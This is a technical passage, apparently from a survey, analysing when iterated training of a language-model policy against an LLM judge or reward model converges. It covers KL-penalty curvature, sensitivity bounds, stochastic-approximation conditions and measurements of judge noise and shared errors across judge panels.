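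A jump in the optimum does not imply a jump in the trained policy, because training stops after a limited number of steps. Suppose a policy picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starts at an even split, and A scores 0.001 higher than B. The gradient of the expected reward is then at most 0.00025. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, θ has moved by at most 0.025, so the probability of picking A has risen from 50% to at most 50.6%, although the optimal policy always picks A. But if the training code rescales rewards to a standard spread, a gap of 0.001 can count as much as a gap of 0.1, and the policy moves much faster.

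Convexity in the network's weights fails for a different reason. Even in this two-answer example, the training loss (the negative expected reward) curves downwards when θ is negative and upwards when θ is positive, and it flattens out as θ grows without reaching a minimum.

Larger networks also have a symmetry problem. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, generally gives a different weight vector that computes the same function and so has the same loss. A strongly convex loss has only one minimiser, so the swap must leave that minimiser unchanged. All the hidden units in the layer would then have to be identical at the minimiser, and the layer could compute no more than a single unit could.

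Weight decay, which penalizes the size of the weights, does not remove this symmetry, because swapping two units in a layer does not change the penalty either. Weight decay strong enough to make the loss strongly convex would force all the units in a layer to be identical. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights breaks the symmetry, but to make the loss strongly convex it would have to outweigh the loss's most negative curvature, which is hard to bound for a large network.

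### A quadratic penalty on the policy's behaviour

The alternative is to add curvature in the probabilities instead of the weights. Mandal and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning in which the deployed policy changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The total reward is linear in d, so they subtract (λ/2)‖d‖², a quadratic penalty with weight λ.

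Their sensitivity assumption has two parts. The rewards may change by at most ε_r per unit change in d, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p. Under this assumption alone, a stable policy exists. Repeated retraining converges to the stable policy of the penalised problem if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − discount factor)⁴,

where S is the number of states. Retraining converges faster the further λ is above this limit.

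A language model's states are partial texts, and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The transitions therefore don't depend on the policy, so ε_p is zero. Even so, in a toy problem with 1,000 partial texts and a discount factor of 0.99, λ would have to exceed ε_r by a factor of 7.6 × 10¹³. If the developer takes a single gradient step per round, Mandal and colleagues also require λ to be at least 2S, even for a judge that never changes.

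The changing transitions account for much of this. They change the set of occupancy measures that a policy can achieve, so Mandal and colleagues have to work with the dual of the optimisation problem, an equivalent problem in different variables. The argument is shorter when the transitions are fixed. Maximising the penalised reward then amounts to finding the achievable occupancy measure closest to r/λ, where r is the vector of rewards. Projecting two points onto the same convex set never moves them further apart, so each round multiplies the distance between two occupancy measures by at most ε_r/λ. The loop therefore converges whenever λ is above ε_r, regardless of the number of states.

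A two-answer example from Mandal and colleagues shows what the penalty does. Let p be the share of answer A, and suppose the judge scores A at 0.5 − 0.2p and B at 0.5 + 0.2p, so that A loses value as the policy uses it more. Without a penalty, B is better for any positive p, and retraining gives p = 0. At that point both answers score 0.5, so every policy is equally good and the next round could return any of them. With λ = 0.4, retraining follows the rule

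pₜ₊₁ = 1/2 − pₜ/2,

which from p = 1 gives 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 and converges to 1/3. The distance to the stable share halves in every round, as the ratio ε_r/λ = 0.2/0.4 predicts. The general theorem, with one state and a discount factor of zero, would require λ to be above 4.8. Retraining then converges to a share of about 48%, so the policy nearly ignores the scores.

For language models, this quadratic penalty has a further drawback. It pulls the policy towards using all actions equally often, which for text means giving nonsense the same probability as sentences.

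### The KL penalty as a source of curvature

The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model instead of towards an even spread over all actions. For one prompt, the objective is

F(π) = Σ π(y)·s(y) − τ·KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. Xu notes that this penalty also breaks ties, by favouring the optimal policy closest to the reference model.

As noted earlier, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by e^(s(y)/τ), with Z scaling the probabilities to sum to 1:

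π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(s(y)/τ) / Z.

Solving this equation for s(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

F(π) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(π, π*).

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(π, π*) is at least half the squared L1 distance between π and π*. The objective at π is therefore below its maximum by at least τ/2 times that squared distance. Strong convexity gives the same kind of quadratic bound, with γ in place of τ.

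Changing every score by at most Δ moves this optimum by at most Δ/τ in summed absolute change, a bound stated without proof in the section on prompt sensitivity. To prove it, suppose the scores move linearly from their old values to their new ones over one unit of time, and let v(y) be the total change in the score of response y. At each moment, the probability of y changes at the rate π(y)·(v(y) − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the average of v under the current policy. The sum of the absolute rates is the average distance of v from its mean, divided by τ. That average distance is at most the standard deviation of v, which is at most Δ because every v(y) lies between −Δ and Δ, so the total change is at most Δ/τ.

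Xu proves the same inequality for an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping choices random. Adding τ·log π_ref(y) to each score gives the KL version. For per-token rewards, Xu's bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − discount factor), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. This factor does not appear when a judge gives one score to a whole response, because the response counts as a single action.

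The bound is tight near an even split. If A's score rises by a small Δ and B's falls by Δ, A's share rises by Δ/(2τ) and B's falls by the same amount, for a total change of Δ/τ. When the policy already picks A 88% of the time, the same score change moves the shares only about 42% as far.

It follows, as in the earlier convergence condition, that if ε_r is below τ, the loop contracts with ρ = ε_r/τ and has exactly one stable policy. With many prompts, the distance between two policies is the largest summed change on any one prompt. The argument does not involve the network's weights, so the objective can be non-convex in them as long as training finds the optimum.

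The bound of Δ/τ also limits how far a judge swap moves the stable policy. Suppose that the new judge scores every response within Δ of the old judge, whichever policy the developer deploys, and let δ be the distance between the two stable policies. Part of this distance comes directly from the swap, at most Δ/τ. The rest arises because the judge responds to the change in policy, which adds at most (ε_r/τ)·δ. Hence δ ≤ Δ/τ + (ε_r/τ)·δ, and

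δ ≤ Δ / (τ − ε_r).

With τ = 0.1 and ε_r = 0.05, the loop halves its distance to the stable policy every round, and a swap moves the stable policy by at most 20Δ. A swap that changes scores by up to 0.02 can move it by 0.4, shifting up to 20% of the probability from some responses to others. If the judge's scores did not depend on the policy, the bound would be half as large. For a swap that changes scores by 0.1, the bound is 2, the largest possible distance between two distributions, so it is uninformative.

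A larger τ makes the loop more stable but less responsive to quality. In the next table, ε_r is fixed at 0.05 and Δ at 0.02. The last column shows how often the policy picks the better of two answers whose scores stay 0.2 apart, when the reference model picks each answer with probability 0.5.

| Penalty weight τ | Contraction factor | Rounds for a hundredfold reduction | Largest shift after a swap | Share of the better answer |
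|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.83 | 26 | 2 (no limit) | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.13 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.04 | 60% |

Real training stops short of the optimum. If a round ends with the objective at most g below its best value on every prompt, the identity for F implies that the KL divergence from π* is at most g/τ, so by Pinsker's inequality the policy is within √(2g/τ) of the optimum. For τ = 0.1 and g = 0.001, this bound is about 0.14. With ρ = 0.5, errors from successive rounds add up to at most twice this bound, so in the long run the policy stays within about 0.28 of the stable policy.

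Measuring g is harder because it requires the best possible value, τ·log Z, where Z is the average of e^(s/τ) over the reference model's responses. At τ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 counts about 22,000 times as much in that average as one that scores 0. An estimate from a limited sample can miss rare, high-scoring responses and make training look closer to its optimum than it is.

### Is iterated RLHF ε-sensitive?

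Wolf and colleagues apply the performative prediction theorem to iterated RLHF with the reward model as the learner. They conclude in an appendix that the map from the reward model's parameters to the data is "generally not ε-sensitive", because small changes in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy.

The conclusion holds without a penalty, because the optimum jumps at ties. But their policy objective includes a KL penalty with weight 10⁻⁴. As shown earlier, the map then has a finite sensitivity if the scores change at a bounded rate with the reward model's parameters and policy training reaches its optimum.

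The resulting constant is useless in practice. With τ = 10⁻⁴, the bound of Δ/τ on the policy's movement reaches 2, the largest movement possible, once any score changes by 0.0002. Convergence would require ε_r to be below 0.0001. Moving half of the policy's probability to other responses could then change no score by more than 0.0001 after the reward model is retrained. Wolf and colleagues retrain the reward model each round from a base model with a randomly initialised output layer, which almost certainly changes scores by more than that. Their reward model's scores have no fixed range, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those for a judge that scores from 0 to 1. If the scores spread over a range of 10, τ = 10⁻⁴ is equivalent to τ = 10⁻⁵ on a scale from 0 to 1.

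Their experiments also show that the penalty did little to constrain the policy. In the first round, the policy's true quality collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200 nats, where the penalty subtracts only 0.02 from the reward. The limit of 6,000 training steps probably did more than the penalty to keep the policy near the starting model.

The theorem also requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex in its parameters, and this condition fails along with sensitivity. Wolf and colleagues list the requirement but base their conclusion on sensitivity alone. Their reward models are neural networks, so the symmetry between hidden units rules out strong convexity.

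A loop may settle without a guarantee, and the one Wolf and colleagues ran improved in every configuration. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. Each configuration ran for four iterations with eight random seeds, except for one that had four seeds. The last iteration always gave the best results, but for most methods the gains faded after the third. Some overoptimisation, in which the policy scores highly on the reward model without correspondingly high quality, remained after the fourth iteration in every configuration.

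The fading gains are consistent with a loop approaching a stable point, but four rounds are too few to distinguish this from slow drift or a long cycle. Wolf and colleagues also compared each round's reward model with the large reward model, not with the previous round's, so their measurements do not show whether the reward model had stopped changing.

The best-performing setup restarted the policy from the same initial model in every round and trained the reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. Restarting removes the policy's dependence on earlier reward models. Pooling the data also weakens the feedback loop, because the new data in rounds two, three and four make up a half, a third and a quarter of the training set, respectively.

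Policies that instead continued from the previous round did worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that started from a blend of the previous policy's initial and final weights improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

### Curvature in the predictions

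A loss that is non-convex in a network's weights is often convex in the network's outputs. Squared error is the simplest example, since it is a parabola in the prediction. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, use this to prove convergence without convexity in the weights. They let the data depend on the deployed prediction function f instead of the parameters, and they assume four things:

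- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is never longer than M.
- The chi-squared divergence between the data from two models is at most a constant, written ε_χ here, times the average squared difference between their predictions. (The chi-squared divergence sums the squared difference in the probability of each data point, divided by that probability under one of the two models.)
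- The average squared difference between two models' predictions on the original data, before any deployment, is at most C times their average squared difference on the data from any deployed model.

Suppose first that the set of available models is convex, which means that the average of any two models' predictions is also available. Retraining then multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most √(C·ε_χ)·M/γ. If this factor is below 1, the predictions converge to a unique stable function. The weights may not converge, because many weight vectors give the same predictions.

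Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set, because representing the average of two networks generally takes a larger one. For these models, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. If the networks can approximate the best possible predictions to within an error κ, and a reverse form of the fourth assumption also holds, the predictions converge to a neighbourhood of the stable function, and the size of that neighbourhood is proportional to κ. The convergence condition is also twice as strict, since 2√(C·ε_χ)·M/γ must be below 1.

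The chi-squared divergence is a demanding measure, but the earth mover's distance cannot replace it. In a counterexample by Mofakhami and colleagues, each model has a number u between 1 and 3, and deploying the model moves all the data to a single point that depends on u. Retraining follows the rule uₜ₊₁ = 3.75/uₜ, so a model that starts at 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 and never converges. The cycle occurs at any positive sensitivity measured by the earth mover's distance. The chi-squared condition excludes the example because models with different u put their data on different points, which makes the divergence infinite.

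This exclusion also affects judge loops in which the policy is the learner. If each data point contains a response and its score, and a deterministic judge scores the same response 3.0 under one policy and 3.1 under another, each policy produces data points that the other cannot. The divergence is then infinite, even though the scores differ by only 0.1. A judge that gives every possible score positive probability avoids the problem.

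The theorem fits reward models better. A policy that samples without a cutoff gives every response a positive probability, so the data from any two policies cover the same responses. But ε_χ can be too large for the theorem to apply. Suppose a reward model learns by squared error to predict ratings between 0 and 1, so γ and M are both 1, and the developer trains the policy to its optimum under a KL penalty with weight τ. If the reward model initially scores all responses equally, the optimal policy is the reference model. Changing the scores by small amounts v(y) that average to zero multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + v(y)/τ, so the chi-squared divergence is about the average of v(y)², divided by τ². ε_χ is therefore at least 1/τ², and since C is at least 1, the condition for convex sets of models requires τ to be above 1.

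The condition for neural networks requires τ to be above 2. A policy with τ = 2 hardly responds to its reward. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the policy picks one that scores 1 over one that scores 0 only 62% of the time.

Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theorem on a credit-scoring task with a network that had one hidden layer of six units. Rejected applicants redrew the features they could easily change, such as the number of open credit lines. The guarantee for neural networks holds in this setup when every applicant's chance of rejection is at least about two thirds, because this limits how much the bank's predictions can differ between applicants. The runs with minimum rejection chances of 70% and 90% converged as predicted, while the guarantee does not cover the runs at 10% and 40%.

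### Settling for a small gradient

If a loss has several minima, deploying the best model for the current data no longer picks out a single model. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) therefore replaces stability with a weaker property. A model is stationary performatively stable if the average gradient of its loss is zero on the data that its own deployment produces. Gradient descent on those data would not change such a model, even if a better one exists.

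Li and Wai analyse stochastic gradient descent that deploys the model after every step. They assume that the loss is β-smooth in the weights and bounded below, and that the sampled gradient has bounded variance. The data must also have a finite sensitivity ε, measured in either earth mover's distance or total-variation distance. For earth mover's distance, the loss must be Lipschitz in the data with constant L. For total-variation distance, the loss must be at most ℓ_max in absolute value, and L stands for 2ℓ_max.

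In the simplest case, the standard deviation of the sampled gradient is at most σ. After N steps of size 1/√N, with N large enough, the expected squared length of the average gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, plus a bias of

4Lε·(σ + Lε).

More training does not reduce this bias, but the result holds for every finite ε, with no threshold like γ/β. Li and Wai explain that the threshold disappears because they require the loss itself to be bounded or Lipschitz in the data, which a strongly convex loss may not satisfy.

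Their second scheme takes many steps between deployments. As the number of steps grows, the bias due to noise disappears, leaving a term proportional to ε². This scheme also requires every sampled gradient to be bounded in length. In one experiment, they trained a spam filter with 3,421 weights against senders who adapted their emails to it. Deploying after every step brought the filter close to a stationary point at every strength of adaptation they tried. Taking many steps between deployments became relatively more efficient when the adaptation was stronger.

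The theorem has a natural interpretation when the learner is the policy in a judge loop. If the loss is the negative of the judge's score times the log-probability of the response, each step of the algorithm is a step of basic policy gradient training. A stationary performatively stable policy is then one that policy gradient training would not change under the judge's current scores.

Applied directly, however, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The earlier bound for a frozen judge limits the sensitivity in total variation to at most G/2, where G bounds the expected length of the gradient of a response's log-probability. Even if ℓ_max were only 1, the bias would be at least 4G². But with scores between 0 and 1, the squared length of the average gradient is always at most G².

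The bound is this loose because it treats the change in the policy's own responses as a reaction of the environment. The proof by Li and Wai still works if only the change in the judge's scores counts as a reaction, although they do not treat this case. Lε then becomes ε_r·G, since a unit step in the weights changes the response probabilities by at most G and each score by at most ε_r·G. The bias is 4ε_r·G·(σ + ε_r·G), which is zero for a frozen judge. Without noise, an ε_r of 0.05 limits the bias to 1% of G², so the remaining gradient is at most a tenth of its largest possible length. For a judge that compares each response with one from the current policy, the general limit of ε_r ≤ 1/2 gives a bias of G² even without noise, which does not restrict the gradient.

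A small gradient is also a much weaker result than a stable policy. Suppose a policy picks the worse of two answers 99.9% of the time, although the better answer scores 0.1 higher. The gradient of its expected reward is only about 0.0001, because it almost never samples the better answer. The guarantee does not rule out cycles either, because a policy can keep moving slowly while its gradient stays small. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) also relaxes strong convexity, but to find performative optima rather than stable points. Its main results assume that the optimum is itself stable.

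### A self-rewarding model with enough curvature

A simple enough model that grades its own responses can satisfy the original theorem's curvature condition. In a linear softmax model, the probability of each output is proportional to e^(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed vector of features for that output. A language model is a linear softmax model for each token if the developer freezes every layer except the last. The negative log-probability of any fixed text is then a convex function of θ, and its curvature equals the variance of the features under the model. This variance vanishes as the model becomes certain of its output, so strong convexity still needs a penalty. The following calculation combines standard facts with the earlier bounds and is not a published result.

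Suppose that every feature vector has length at most 1, and that the model writes two 1,000-token responses and then samples a 500-token verdict on which is better. The developer trains the model to make the winning response more likely, using the average loss per token plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting point. The 2,500 sampled tokens give G ≤ √2500 = 50, so if any two distinct data points are a distance of 1 apart, the sensitivity ε is at most 25. Each token's gradient is the difference between the model's average feature vector and the token's own, so its length is at most 2. The gradients for two data points therefore differ by at most 4, so β for the data is 4. The penalty makes γ at least λ, so ρ is at most 100/λ and the loop provably converges if λ is above 100.

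Such a penalty allows almost no learning. The average gradient of the unpenalised loss has length at most 2, so with λ = 100, θ can move at most 2/λ = 0.02 from its starting point. The log-odds between any two tokens then change by at most 0.04, enough to raise a token's probability from 50% to 51%.

### Which conditions a judge-trained language model meets

The rows below assume scores between 0 and 1.

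| Result | Source of curvature | Does a judge-trained language model meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | The loss, in the weights | No, for networks with hidden layers. If only the last layer trains, yes, but the penalty then prevents almost all learning |
| Mandal and colleagues | A quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure | Only with an impractically large penalty under the general theorem. With fixed transitions, λ > ε_r is enough |
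| Full retraining under a KL penalty | The penalty weight τ | Yes, if ε_r is below τ and each round of training ends near its optimum |
| Mofakhami and colleagues | The loss, in the predictions | For a reward model trained by squared error, only if τ is above 2 |
| Li and Wai | None | Yes, in the version with ε_r, while the smoothness constant stays finite, but the conclusion is only a small gradient |

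The KL condition is the easiest to act on, because the developer sets τ and can estimate ε_r from saved checkpoints, as described earlier. For a frozen judge, any positive τ satisfies it. For a judge that compares each response with one from the current policy, ε_r is at most 1/2, so any τ above 1/2 satisfies it. At τ = 1/2, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the policy picks an answer that scores 1 over an answer that scores 0 about 88% of the time. A smaller τ may also work, but the developer would first have to show that the judge's ε_r is below 1/2.

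## Noise in the judge's scores

The condition that ε_r be below τ concerns the judge's average scores, but each training step uses scores from only one or a few calls. Two calls with the same prompt can return different scores, so a step can move the policy the wrong way even when the average scores would move it the right way. Stochastic approximation theory splits each step into a mean direction and noise, and gives conditions under which the noise cancels out over many steps.

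### When noise cancels out

Write the update as

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηₖ(h(θₖ) + ξₖ₊₁),

where ηₖ is the step size, ξₖ₊₁ is the noise, and the mean direction h(θ) is the direction the learner would take with unlimited samples and judge calls. For stochastic gradient descent, h(θ) is minus the average gradient on the data that θ produces. The first three of the standard conditions below follow Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*. The fourth comes from an earlier textbook by Borkar, as restated in *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise* (2024).

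1. The mean direction h is Lipschitz.
2. Given everything that has happened so far, the noise has an expected value of zero, and its expected squared length is at most C(1 + ‖θₖ‖²) for some constant C.
3. The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
4. The parameters stay bounded with probability 1.

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the third condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the parameters can move any distance, while their squares add up to about 1.64, which limits the total noise. Step sizes of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink too fast, and the parameters may stop short of the target. With a constant step size, the parameters keep fluctuating.

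Under these conditions, the parameters eventually follow the path that h alone would produce, which can end at a stable point or in a closed cycle. A path that always climbs the gradient of a fixed function cannot cycle, because the function's value keeps rising along it. Borkar points out that when the data depend on the parameters, the average gradient is generally not the gradient of the average loss, so this argument doesn't apply. The four conditions therefore control the noise, but ruling out cycles requires a further condition such as ρ < 1.

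The fourth condition can fail even for the previous section's two-answer policy, because without a penalty no finite θ maximizes its expected reward. *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (2015) sets out the Borkar–Meyn theorem's test, which computes h(cθ)/c for ever larger c and checks whether motion along the limiting direction always returns to zero. A KL penalty gives the two-answer policy a finite target but does not pass the test, because h approaches zero once the policy almost always picks the same answer. Weight decay with strength λ does pass, since the limit is then −λθ. In a deep network, other parts of h may grow faster than θ, and the test may be inconclusive again.

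### Bounded variance

Judges meet the variance condition easily. Scores on a scale from 1 to 10 have a variance of at most 20.25, which a judge reaches by giving only 1s and 10s, equally often. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.25.

However, the condition applies to the update, and a policy gradient step multiplies the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability. That gradient has no fixed limit because it depends on the network's weights. For example, in a chain of three weights with output w₁w₂w₃x, the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂w₃x. Its square grows with the fourth power of the weights' scale, but the second condition allows only the second power, and capping the score at 10 cannot make up the difference.

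Developers often clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. Clipping bounds the variance but can change the mean. Suppose the sampled gradient is 10 on a tenth of the samples and −0.5 on the rest, for a mean of 0.55. Clipping at a length of 1 changes the mean to −0.35, so the learner moves in the opposite direction on average.

Rescaling the scores can also amplify noise. If training code divides raw scores by the standard deviation of a small batch, the result has no upper limit, and a score of 7 becomes 700 when the standard deviation is 0.01. Subtracting the batch mean first keeps every rescaled score in a group of eight within 2.65 of zero, but noise makes up more of the variance as the eight responses become more alike. Suppose the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Noise makes up 8% of the variance in the rescaled scores if the responses' true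 quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and 100% if all eight are equally good. The rescaled scores are as large in the second case as in the first, so a policy near its stable point may receive updates as large as at the start of training, but with little information in them.

### Asking a judge the same question fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, in random order and at a temperature of 1. The judges could choose A, B or a tie. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The median question had a flip rate of only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight questions per judge exceeded 20%, and one reached 56%.

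At a temperature of 0, with ten verdicts per question, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computing systems, which can process the same request slightly differently each time.

The judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for the same answer had a variance of 0.359, less than a fiftieth of the theoretical maximum. But the standard deviation, about 0.6 points, was larger than the average gap between the two answers, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If two answers differ by 0.3 points and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the better answer gets the higher score only 64% of the time.

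Yagubyan then rewrote the judges' prompt and tested both versions on 10 of the questions, with 20 trials per judge and prompt. The second prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, 2 for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, two sets of 20 verdicts under the same prompt will have different majorities about 30% of the time. Unlike Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark, the experiment does not control for this.

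With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the answer labelled A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote all the answers labelled A, so it may have preferred its own style. If order does affect the judge's choice, randomizing the order also raises the flip rates, which then reflect position effects as well as chance.

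Other judges are inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) across three runs on MT-Bench was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

### What averaging leaves behind

Whether the noise has a mean of zero depends on the baseline. The errors of independent calls average to zero by definition if they are measured from the judge's own average score, but they may not if they are measured from a response's true quality. For example, a judge may favour long answers in every call. Such a bias is part of the mean direction h, so it does not violate the second condition. Like a fixed wording of the instructions, it only changes which policy the loop converges to.

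Suppose two answers are equally good, the judge gives the longer one 0.05 extra on average, and τ is 0.1. If the reference model gives the two equal probability, the best policy picks the longer answer 62% of the time. Random errors of the same size would leave the split at 50%.

Combining repeated verdicts reduces only the random error in a judge's scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. Position, length and wording can still bias the majority of 50. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a position effect but not a length effect, because length is a property of the response.

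Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges each score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between repeated scores accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, differences in the judges' overall strictness for 16.7%, and disagreements about particular essays beyond overall strictness for 14.3%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, but lowering the temperature to 0 shifted no judge's average score by more than 9 points.

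A judge's overall strictness does no harm in training, since shifting every score by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged, but disagreements between judges about particular essays can do harm. Together with random noise, these disagreements give a single score a typical error of about 73 points, measured against the average judge after removing differences in strictness. Averaging ten calls lowers the error only to about 60.

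When the total number of judge calls is fixed, repeated calls on the same response also make the average update noisier. Let V_s be the variance in the update from which responses the policy samples, and V_j the variance from the judge's randomness in a single call. With N calls in total and k calls per response, the average update has a variance of (kV_s + V_j)/N, which is lowest at k = 1. A developer who can generate responses with little compute should therefore score more responses once each.

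Noise in the judge's scores biases training if the developer trains on the top-ranked response in each group, rather than making updates proportional to the score. Suppose seven responses always score 7 and an eighth scores 5 or 9 with equal probability. All eight have the same average, but the eighth ranks first half of the time, so training favours the response that the judge scores most erratically. Averaging repeated calls to the judge helps in this case, because it reduces the spread of the scores before they are ranked.

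### Panels make shared mistakes

Averaging the scores of several different judges also reduces error. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to an estimated 2.18 independent judges. The same calculation gives a limit of 2.6 for any number of similar judges. On 51 questions, all nine contradicted the human majority. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. The predicted accuracy for a panel with independent errors was about 94%, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual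 accuracy and that prediction.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family provides more independent information than adding another prompt for the same model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and to 2.89 on a safety dataset.

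Kohli ran every judge at a temperature of 0, so most of the shared errors are probably fixed mistakes that would recur in every training round. Averaging the nine judges' scores would still leave 46% of the variance of one judge's errors, compared with 11% if the errors were independent. The remaining errors change the mean direction and shift the stable policy.

### Errors that carry over

The second condition also rules out errors that are predictable from earlier steps. Errors shared within a single step do not violate it, but they raise the variance. If the errors in 64 scores correlate by 0.1, the variance of their average is 11% of the variance of a single score, compared with 1.6% if the errors were independent. Errors can correlate if one call scores the whole batch or if the developer draws one wording of the instructions for all 64 responses. Sub-scores from one call also share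 errors. Sunkavalli found that residuals for five essay criteria had a median correlation of 0.31 when several judges scored all criteria in one call, and 0.16 when each criterion had its own call.

Errors that persist from one step to the next violate the condition. If the developer stores a verdict and reuses it whenever the same response appears, its error acts as a fixed bias. Training ten times on one judged batch has a similar effect. The summed error then has a variance of 100σ², compared with 10σ² for ten independent errors.

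A judge's scores can also depend on earlier rounds, for example if its prompt quotes recent responses or if it compares new responses with a stored pool. Such dependence is common in reinforcement learning. According to *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the strict zero-mean condition holds for a basic form of Q-learning and a few other very special cases.

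The theory handles this with Markov noise, in which the data come from a changing state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the current parameters θ. Borkar requires these probabilities to change at a bounded rate with θ, and the state to have exactly one long-run distribution for each fixed θ. The parameters then follow the update direction averaged over that distribution. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) extends the Borkar–Meyn test to this setting.

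For a judge, the second requirement means that the influence of past responses on its scores must fade. A pool that discards its oldest entries meets this requirement, because if the policy stopped changing, the pool would eventually hold only that policy's responses. A rubric based on the first batch and never revised does not, because that batch influences every later score. Borkar analyses processes of this kind, in which the learner follows one of several possible mean directions depending on the first few observations. Two runs that start with different batches can therefore converge to different policies, and longer training does not remove the difference.

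*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) proves convergence when the data shift gradually in response to each model, as when loan applicants need months to adapt to a new credit model. The data lag behind the current model, so the sampled gradient is biased even given the past. Under the original theorem's conditions on the loss and on ε, the expected squared error still falls in proportion to 1/T, and the parameters stay bounded without a separate assumption. In a credit simulation, the learner converged more slowly when applicants adapted more slowly.

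Two of Li and Wai's assumptions are stricter than usual. For every possible data point, the gap between the sampled gradient and its mean must stay under a limit, which may grow in proportion to the distance from the stable point. The state's dependence on its past must also fade quickly enough, and the constant in their bound is larger when it fades more slowly. A slowly changing judge can meet the second requirement, but a neural-network policy does not give a strongly convex loss. Without strong convexity, Li and Wai guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, up to a bias, much as in their later work on non-convex losses.

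### Feedback amplifies noise

Even well-behaved noise does more damage when the judge reacts to the policy. Consider a learner with one parameter, a constant step size η and independent noise with variance σ². Suppose the loss has curvature γ, and the data's reaction cancels part of the pull towards the stable point θₛ, as in the coin example. The remaining pull is the effective strong convexity from the first section, c = γ − εβ, and

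θₖ₊₁ − θₛ = (1 − ηc)(θₖ − θₛ) + ηξₖ₊₁.

Each step multiplies the variance v of θ by (1 − ηc)² and adds η²σ². In the long run the two effects balance, so v = (1 − ηc)²v + η²σ², and solving for v gives

v = ησ² / (c(2 − ηc)).

With η = 0.01, γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Feedback εβ | Remaining pull c | Long-run variance | Steps for an error to fade to about a third |
|---|---|---|---|
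| 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 10,000 |

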